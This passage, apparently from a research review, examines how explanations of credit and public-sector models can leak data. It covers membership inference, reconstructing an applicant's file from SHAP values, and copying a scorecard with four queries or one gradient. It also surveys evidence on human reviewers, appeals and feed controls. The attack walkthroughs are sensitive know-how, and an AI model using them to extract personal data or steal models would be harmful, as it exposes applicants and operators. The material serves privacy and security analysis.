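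Two studies extended the attacks on counterfactuals. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) needed only one explanation per person, after setting the cut-off with as few as 30 people whose membership they knew. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a collection of counterfactuals that the model's operator had given to other people, plus a small sample from the same population, without querying the model. The table shows the attacks' AUC for telling members from non-members, where 0.5 is guessing. Each range covers several methods of producing counterfactuals.

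| Data | Features | AUC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 600 | 0.92–0.98 | Hamdache and colleagues |
| Places people visited | 446 | 0.81–0.87 | Hamdache and colleagues |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 6,170 | 0.68–0.88 | Hamdache and colleagues |
| Rearrests (the COMPAS data) | 8 | 0.60–0.69 | Babaei and colleagues |
| Home equity credit | 23 | 0.49–0.68 | Pawelczyk and colleagues |
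| Home equity credit | 23 | 0.49–0.53 | Babaei and colleagues |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 42 | 0.50–0.51 | Pawelczyk and colleagues |
| Incomes in the US census | 14 | 0.49–0.52 | Hamdache and colleagues |

The attacks worked best on records with hundreds or thousands of features and mostly failed on records the size of those a lender keeps. Overfitting probably explains the difference. In the experiments by Shokri and colleagues, a model for the shopping records correctly classified all of its training examples but only 75% of new ones. A model for the census data correctly classified about 85% of both, which left an attacker almost nothing to exploit. A lender can measure the gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones for its own model in minutes. The COMPAS data have few features but also cover few people, and Babaei and colleagues point to earlier evidence that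 models memorise more of a small dataset.

Even the attack with the highest figure for home equity credit would mostly name the wrong people if it were used on a large population. At a strict setting, it recognised 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly named 1% of everyone else. If the lender had trained its model on 5,000 people from a city of a million, the attacker would correctly name about 260 people and wrongly name about 9,950. The attack is more useful to someone who already suspects that a particular person is in the data. Its success also depends on the model. When Babaei and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on home equity data, it did no better than guessing.

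An attacker can sometimes infer whose data trained a model without seeing an explanation. Someone who knows the correct answer for each person could guess "member" whenever the model is right. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this would succeed 62.5% of the time on the shopping model above. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who could already see how large the model's errors were. But a lender that sends applicants only a decision and an explanation doesn't reveal those errors, so the explanation may then be the main source of leaked personal data.

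A lender also can't assume an explanation is safe because one attack on it failed. Shokri and colleagues could learn nothing from LIME explanations, but Hamdache and colleagues used LIME's straight line to estimate the distance to the boundary and were right about 85% of the people in the shopping data. All these experiments used public datasets and models the researchers had trained themselves. They show what can leak, but they don't measure how often anyone exploits it.

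### Explanations that show other people

Some explanations directly disclose a real person's record. A lender might explain a refusal by describing the most similar customer it approved, which is easy to understand and guarantees a realistic example. Suppose this customer is a 41-year-old dentist from the applicant's village, with an income of 39, debts of 12 and two missed payments. The applicant may well recognise the dentist and so learn about the dentist's debts. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack.

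They propose *k-anonymous* counterfactuals, which describe a profile shared by at least k people. The lender could leave out the age, job and village and give ranges, such as incomes of 35 to 40 and debts of 10 to 12. But with two missed payments, someone with an income of 35 and debts of 12 scores −0.3 and is refused, so the example no longer shows what is enough for approval. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same problem in experiments, where anonymising counterfactuals usually protected sensitive facts better but left far fewer of the suggestions valid.

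Shokri and colleagues tested explanations that list the training examples with the most influence on a decision. For people in the training data, the five most influential examples included the person's own record for 63% of hospital patients and 21% of people in the census data. One systematic series of queries recovered 99.4% of a collection of 1,800 animal photos, but only about 4–5% of the hospital and census records. Asking about each recovered record then exposed significant parts of the training data.

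Unusual people were often at greater risk. In the census data, the software revealed 40% of people of Asian or Pacific origin, nearly twice the overall rate, but only 16% of Black people, which was below the overall rate. In the hospital data, it revealed every child under ten, though there were only about four.

A lender can avoid most of this by generating examples instead of using real records. Two of the counterfactual programs that Babaei and colleagues tested create examples by altering the applicant's own file, and those examples almost never matched a training record.

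### A letter that gives back the file

An explanation can also reveal the file of the person who receives it. In the loan example, SHAP gave the refused applicant −1.0 for income, −0.6 for debt and −0.75 for missed payments, compared with average values of 40, 8 and 0.5. Anyone who knows the formula and sees these shares can work backwards:

income = 40 + (−1.0 / 0.1) = 30

debt = 8 + (−0.6 / −0.15) = 12

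missed payments = 0.5 + (−0.75 / −0.5) = 2

Toma and Kikuchi proved this for linear models with exact Shapley values, according to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's features from Shapley values on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Theirs is therefore the privacy attack tested closest to real use, though the study didn't involve a working lender. In another study in the review, Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from attributions even when the model hadn't received that feature.

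An ordinary refusal letter, which ranks the reasons without giving numbers, reveals much less than detailed attributions do. A lender that sends detailed attributions should protect them as carefully as the applicant's file, because they may reveal as much as a payslip if stolen.

### What differential privacy costs

*Differential privacy* limits how much any published result can depend on one person. An algorithm A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

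P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular person's record was used. The algorithm achieves this by adding random noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues derive what this means for membership inference. If the method that produces counterfactuals is differentially private, no attack can have a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on members and non-members) above

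1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2

This is 55% for ε = 0.1, 82% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 3, so a lender that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little.

The noise can ruin an explanation that draws on few people's data. To calculate SHAP shares, the lender needs the average income of a comparison group. Suppose it counts incomes above 100,000 euros as 100,000. In a group of 1,000 applicants, changing one person's record can move the average by at most 100 euros. With ε = 1, the standard method adds noise of about that size, which changes the applicant's income share by about 0.01. In a branch with 50 customers, one person can move the average by up to 2,000 euros, so the noise is typically about that large and changes her share by about 0.2. When the lender compared her with her branch, her income share was only −0.2, so the noise could erase it or double it.

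This noise protects the comparison group. To protect the people in the training data, the lender must add noise while it trains the model. Any explanation calculated only from the finished model then has the same protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that such training lowers accuracy even on fairly simple tasks and may move the boundary, so refused applicants must change more to be approved. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that practical settings weakened attacks but could substantially damage the model's accuracy and its explanations. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes accuracy, explanation quality and resistance to attacks as competing aims.

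In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues report that trimming, masking or blurring explanations reduced leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Unlike differential privacy, this method doesn't guarantee protection against untried attacks. It is probably still a better choice than heavy noise for a lender with a small model and no sign of overfitting. A hospital with thousands of features per patient has more reason to accept the noise in exchange for the guarantee.

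### Copying the model

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers. For the loan formula, these four queries are enough:

| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Income counts 0.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | Debt counts −0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | A missed payment counts −0.5 |

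If the lender also returns the *gradient* (the slope for each feature), one query is enough. The refused applicant would receive her score of −0.8 and the slopes 0.1, −0.15 and −0.5, and could calculate the constant as −0.8 − (3 − 1.8 − 1) = −1.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the same effect in neural networks in 2019. According to a summary by Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker can, under certain assumptions, copy a network with one hidden layer of h units using a number of gradient queries that grows roughly as h × log h. With answers alone, the number must grow at least as fast as h times the number of features. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only answers. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. In another study of image models,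 where the attacker had no suitable data to start with, copying still took 2.5 million queries with gradients, down from 20 million without them.

Counterfactuals make a model easier to copy because each one marks a point near the decision boundary. The refused applicant learns that she needs 8,000 euros more income or about 5,330 euros less debt. Since both changes have the same effect on her score, a thousand euros of debt must count 1.5 times as much as a thousand of income. Aïvodji and colleagues copied a model of census incomes with 1,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases. Later researchers used the nearest possible counterfactuals to copy decision trees and random forests exactly. Günther and colleagues had found that an applicant learns more from a provably nearest counterfactual than from an ordinary one, and a competitor learns more from it for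 the same reason.

Small models therefore give away different things from large ones. A three-feature scorecard can memorise very little about past customers, but a few scores are enough to work out its whole formula. A large network is harder to copy but more likely to have memorised personal data. A lender that publishes its scorecard no longer risks having the formula stolen, but competitors can use it and applicants can try to game it.

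### Cheating the score or improving it

*Strategic classification* is the study of decisions about people who change their features in response to the rule. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2016, as a game in which the operator chooses a rule f and each person then picks the file z that maximises

value of approval × f(z) − cost of changing x into z

Here x is the person's current file, and f(z) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The operator tries to choose a rule that stays accurate after people respond.

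Some changes make applicants more likely to repay and others only raise the score, but in this simple form the game counts them all as manipulation. An applicant who pays off 6,000 euros of debt has more money left each month for the new loan, unlike one who moves the debt into a relative's name for a week. Both applicants score 0.1, and the advice to get debts below 6,670 euros encourages both kinds of change.

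Whether the lender loses by disclosing its advice depends on how many applicants repay their debts and how many just hide them. If the formula is right about the effect of repaying debt, applicants who repay their debts have a 52.5% chance of repaying the new loan, while those who hide them still have a 31% chance. A lender that requires an average of 50% can accept the applicants who appear to have followed its advice as long as no more than about 12% of them are hiding debts. If it kept the advice secret, it would also lose the customers who would have improved.

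Gaming is the risk with the best evidence from real use. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) documented it in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Around the time the government released the formula to local officials, an unusual number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the threshold. Releasing the formula only to officials didn't prevent gaming, and the timing suggests that officials took part.

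### Making features costly to fake

A lender can disclose a rule more safely if the features it uses are hard to fake. It could use an applicant's average debt over the past year instead of her debt on the day she applies. Moving 6,000 euros of debt off her record for a week would lower that average by only about 115 euros and raise her score by 0.017. She would have to keep the debt off her record for nearly 11 months to be approved. But an applicant who really pays off 6,000 euros would have to wait just as long, unless the lender accepts proof of repayment.

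A lender can also give less weight to features that are easy to fake. Suppose a phone-based lender gives w points for each extra call a person makes per day. If making m extra calls takes effort worth ½ × c × m² points to the person, they do best by making m = w/c extra calls, which raises their score by w²/c. Halving the weight reduces the gain from faking to a quarter. If c were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the lender could raise its threshold to match, but errors arise because faking is easier for some people than for others.

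*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this approach in a field experiment in Kenya, where digital lenders use phone data to judge applicants. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers paid them according to how an algorithm classified them. The researchers estimated how hard different behaviours were to change and built those estimates into the decision rules. These rules outperformed ordinary machine-learning rules when people knew how the algorithm decided and had a reason to game it. The participants' behaviour and rewards were real, but a bank's customers have more at stake and more time to learn how to game the rules.

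### When secrecy causes mistakes

People can still guess at a rule that is kept secret. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. They prove that this price can be positive, so secrecy can make decisions less accurate.

For example, suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose original score is above 0, but applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.5 through harmless tidying, such as closing unused accounts. The lender therefore sets the threshold at 0.5. If the threshold is public, everyone the lender wants to approve can reach it, and nobody else can.

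Suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret, and applicants conclude from friends' experiences that 0.3 is enough. Someone with a true score of 0.2 raises her score to 0.3 and is refused. Someone at 0.4 thinks he has already passed, does nothing and is refused too. The lender wrongly refuses everyone whose true score is between 0 and 0.5, unless they do more than they think necessary. Secrecy would work if nobody tried to influence their score and the lender set the threshold at 0, but applicants share what they learn. Those with well-informed friends or paid advisers also guess the threshold better, so secrecy can favour them over equally reliable applicants.

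This is a theoretical argument, and it applies better to loans than to fraud checks. Many honest applicants want to adjust to a lending rule, while few honest people need to adjust to a rule for selecting suspicious claims.

### Who gets to see what

Operators can also disclose different things to different people. An applicant might receive her file and the reasons for the decision, an auditor the scores for many files, and a court the formula. Oksuz and colleagues recommend choosing protections according to how information could leak. Limiting queries, for example, doesn't protect stored reports from theft, and adding noise to explanations doesn't help if an attacker can reconstruct them from the model's answers.

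Query limits only partly protect a model from being copied. Stewart's proposed limit of 50 test queries per rejected person wouldn't protect the loan formula, which can be copied with four. An attack that requires 1,000 queries would need 20 rejected people, or one person with 20 accounts, which a lender can make harder by requiring proof of identity before it answers. The limit would still deter casual copying of a large model. Adding noise doesn't reliably stop copying either. In one study in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, a simple disturbance of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

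A judge weighing a trade secret under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could ask how much of it a competitor could already reconstruct from ordinary refusals. Withholding the formula from the applicant protects little if a few scores reveal it. If the model is harder to reconstruct, the lender can offer a zero-knowledge proof instead of disclosing the model.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that limited disclosure tends to entrench secrecy. Writing about the draft AI Act, they distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see the material, from communication, in which an organisation describes what it keeps hidden and outsiders can't check the description. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told families who challenged the system that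 they couldn't access its inputs.

Showing those families their own data would have given them a chance to find mistakes without exposing other families' data or the model's weights. If even knowing which data an agency uses would help fraudsters avoid detection, the agency can often delay disclosure until an investigation ends, or show the file to a judge in the meantime. It has much less reason to withhold the file from a family it has already ordered to repay benefits.

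## Do people correct decisions when they can inspect and adjust them?

Showing a family its file protects the family only if someone finds the mistake and can have it corrected. That person may be an employee who reviews the software's output, an affected person who disputes it, or a social network user who changes the settings. Researchers have tested reviewers far more thoroughly than affected people or social network users.

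### What a reviewer has to get right

Suppose a lender's model is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, and an employee reviews every decision. She corrects 30% of the model's 200 mistakes, which adds 60 right decisions, and wrongly overrules 5% of its 800 right decisions, which removes 40. Together they get 820 right. If a better model is right about 940 applicants and her rates stay the same, she corrects 18 decisions and spoils 47, so the lender would make fewer mistakes without her review.

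Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out such conditions formally. A person who decides with an AI's advice is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when

P(AI wrong, final decision right) > P(AI right, final decision wrong)

In the example, the employee's habits stayed the same when the model improved. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a much stronger AI can also make doctors less likely to correct it, an effect they call the dominance trap.

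An explanation helps a reviewer if it increases the left side of this inequality more than the right. Many researchers expected explanations to do this almost automatically, because people who understand a model should notice when it makes a mistake.

### Seeing how the model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model's predictions when they can inspect the model, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight.

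People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than they were, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula greatly overvalued it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't.

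The formula probably took up participants' attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd layout almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. These results suggest that employees may need a prompt to look for what a formula leaves out, whereas Rudin had argued that employees who can read the formula see the omissions.

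*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied post-hoc explanations with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as they were. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that LIME identified as important were right 88% of the time.

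The overall figure combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which improved their decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such disappointing results. It re-analyzed an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that participants didn't already have. Explanations did improve decisions in another experiment, on detecting deceptive texts, which people find much harder. But such improvement doesn't always justify keeping a person involved in the decision. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of fake hotel reviews in which people with an AI's help were right 74.6% of the time, while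 the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People helped by an AI with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people helped by the same kind of AI without explanations (based on 7,706 people). With a gain of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who sees explanations would do better than one who doesn't about 52.5% of the time. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could easily be due to chance.

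Counterfactuals had an estimated effect of −0.02, with a range of uncertainty from −0.26 to 0.21. The studies measured whether people classified cases correctly, so this result doesn't count against sending counterfactuals to refused applicants, who want to know what to change.

### Explanations from language models

A language model's fluent explanation may help an expert check its reasoning, or may simply persuade her. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or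 no explanation.

Part of that gain may have come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain persisted in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, but this excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

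Radiologists seem to have doubted the model less when it listed five possible diagnoses, although the list should have encouraged doubt. When the model's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw such a list still gave that diagnosis in 63–80% of cases, compared with 25–31% for the other two formats.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also led people to rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

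### Reviewers and biased advice

Laws that require human review rely on reviewers to stop discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers do this by having 528 people screen CVs alongside a simulated AI. Without AI advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a race-biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

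In one experiment, professionals were no more likely to reject advice from a discriminatory AI than from a fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, who reported the results at a conference, studied 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of the two AIs, and they followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever AI gave it.

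Expertise offers some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

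### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, and they need a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova could check whether workers had noticed (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

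Workers often spotted scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records, so they didn't have to infer the mistake from the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The software didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have stopped workers from opening the original records. The study used past decisions, so it can't separate these influences.

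*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county. Teams of about five social workers reviewed reports on 4,681 families or children and could consult a risk score for a random subset of them. Children in the subset with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports as before. The teams didn't simply investigate the reports with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, they had more time to discuss recent changes.

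In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found similar benefits in a randomised study of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, they directed more services to the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

Both trials tested the effect of giving staff a score, but neither compared a score alone with a score plus an explanation. They therefore support giving well-informed staff a prediction and the power to disregard it, but they don't show that staff need to see how the model works.

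*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments across other kinds of work. On average, people and AI together were less accurate than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed these results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and think the average is too pessimistic. In most experiments, participants never learned whether their decisions were right. When they saw explanations but got no such feedback, humans and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 better, though this estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance.

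No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. In the beer review experiment, for example, participants learned the right answer after each review. With explanations, they beat both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Lenders would struggle to provide useful feedback because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid.

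An employer can reduce the influence of AI advice by asking the reviewer to decide first. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and the AI judge a case independently, and a second person decides when the two disagree. This method was more accurate than explained AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgments were hardly better than guessing.

### Control can increase acceptance more than accuracy

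People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make more themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict pupils' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and a model's. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentile points. Nearly as many chose it when the limit was two points.

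Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average because more of them used the model, not necessarily because their adjustments were good. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people knowingly give up some accuracy for control. This fits the flat-price experiments, where participants would have done better on ordinary flats by leaving the model's predictions unchanged.

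A lender may find it worthwhile to let staff make small adjustments to a model's scores if they would otherwise ignore the model. But the finding should concern refused applicants. If a slider that moves a score by two points is enough to make people content with a system, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the system corrects its mistakes.

### How often appeals succeed

People affected by a decision have a strong reason to look for mistakes and often know facts the model lacks. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. Roughly one in eight participants saw their score change, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category.

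Few people do this without help. That same year, the CFPB estimated that fewer than one in five Americans with a credit file obtained a copy of it annually.

Online platforms handle far more disputes. The Digital Services Act requires them to run a complaints system and lets users take disputes to an independent body. According to European Commission figures published in early 2026, users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, though platforms make billions of such decisions a year. The independent bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

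Benefit appeals show a similar pattern, even where officials rather than software make the decisions. British claimants appeal to a tribunal against fewer than one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but in recent years they have won about two thirds of the hearings.

These reversal rates don't show how many decisions were wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 appeal, and 100 win. Half of the appeals succeed, but this shows only that at least 1% of the refusals were wrong. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, 99% were. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all refusals. But people who don't understand the refusal letter, or can't wait months for an answer, may have equally strong cases and never appeal.

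A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. A claimant may bring new medical evidence to a hearing, and a platform may lose by default because it never sent the disputed post for review. A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it can result from good decisions or from reviewers who approve whatever the software decided.

Checking all the decisions gives a much clearer answer. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. A regulator could learn nearly as much from a random sample of a few hundred decisions, drawn from all of them whether or not anyone had challenged them.

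### Whether feed controls change the feed

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report, describes an unusually large test of YouTube's controls. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Mozilla measured how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterward.

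| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They created simulated users that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage, more than any other method, but had little effect on the recommendations next to a video.

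The two results are compatible if the button works for people who use it persistently. The simulated users did nothing but repeatedly reject one topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept watching as usual, so Mozilla's figures are the better guide to what most people experience. Of the 300 American users Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% didn't know the button existed.

Turning off a ranking algorithm may also fail to undo its effects. In a 2023 field experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, but those who switched from it to the chronological feed did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept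 following those accounts after turning it off.

These studies tested buttons and a choice between two feeds, so they can't show whether the newer controls that accept plain-language requests work better. An auditor could test those the same way, by sending some volunteers' requests to the platform, withholding others', and comparing what each group sees.

### One case or the whole model

A successful appeal usually changes one decision and leaves the model unchanged. Correcting a credit record helps that person with every lender that uses the record, but it doesn't help anyone else. Feed controls mainly affect one user's feed, although a platform may also use clicks on "not interested" to train the model that ranks everyone's posts.

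To fix a general fault, the operator has to record its corrections, look for a pattern and change the model. Retraining on the corrections alone is risky because they don't represent all the mistakes. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Maltese. If users appeal 10% of the English removals and 2% of the Maltese ones, and every appeal succeeds, the platform has 100 corrected examples in English and 20 in Maltese. A model trained on these will probably improve more for English, and people who post in Maltese may have even less reason to appeal next time.

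The platform can partly compensate by giving each example a weight of 1 divided by the chance that its author appealed. Each of the 100 English examples then counts ten times and each of the 20 Maltese examples fifty times, so both groups again represent 1,000 mistakes. This works only if the platform knows those chances and the people who appeal resemble those who don't. To work out the chances, the platform needs to know how many posts were wrongly removed, which means reviewing some that nobody appealed, so a random sample is again the better source.

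Decisions also affect which outcomes the operator can observe. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the model predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but the agency is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never investigates. A model trained on such records can overstate the risk to children in the kinds of families the agency has investigated most. Grimon and Mills instead judged the results by hospital admissions, which hospitals record whether or not the agency investigated.

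Retraining a system on reviewers' decisions can also reproduce its bias. In the CV experiment, people often chose the candidates that a biased AI had recommended. An employer that retrained its system on those choices would mistake the system's bias for human judgment. Reviewers who decide before they see the recommendation would provide better training data.

### A trial that would settle the matter

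No study described here has randomly varied what a real lender or agency discloses and then followed the affected people. A lender could do this with its refusal letters. One group would receive the usual reasons, a second would also receive their full file and a simple way to dispute it, and a third would get all of this and be able to try out altered files, as Stewart proposes.

The lender would measure how many applicants in each group got a wrong refusal reversed, how long it took, and how many of those approved later repaid. It shouldn't rely on how many people say they understand the letter. If 2% of applicants now get a refusal reversed and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, it needs about 3,800 people per group, which is feasible for a large bank.

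Independent experts would also have to review a random sample of refusals in every group, whether or not the applicant appealed. Otherwise, the lender couldn't tell whether a letter helped people find real mistakes or just led to more appeals.

A second trial would test the staff. Some teams would see only the score, others the score and an explanation, and others would record their own decision before they saw either. Randomising whole teams is safer than randomising cases, because an employee who learns from explanations in some cases may judge later cases differently without them. The lender would also need to slip in some files with known errors, such as a debt counted twice, and remove them before they affected any customer. It would then judge whether the explanations were useful by weighing the share of these errors each team caught against the number of correct decisions it wrongly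 changed.
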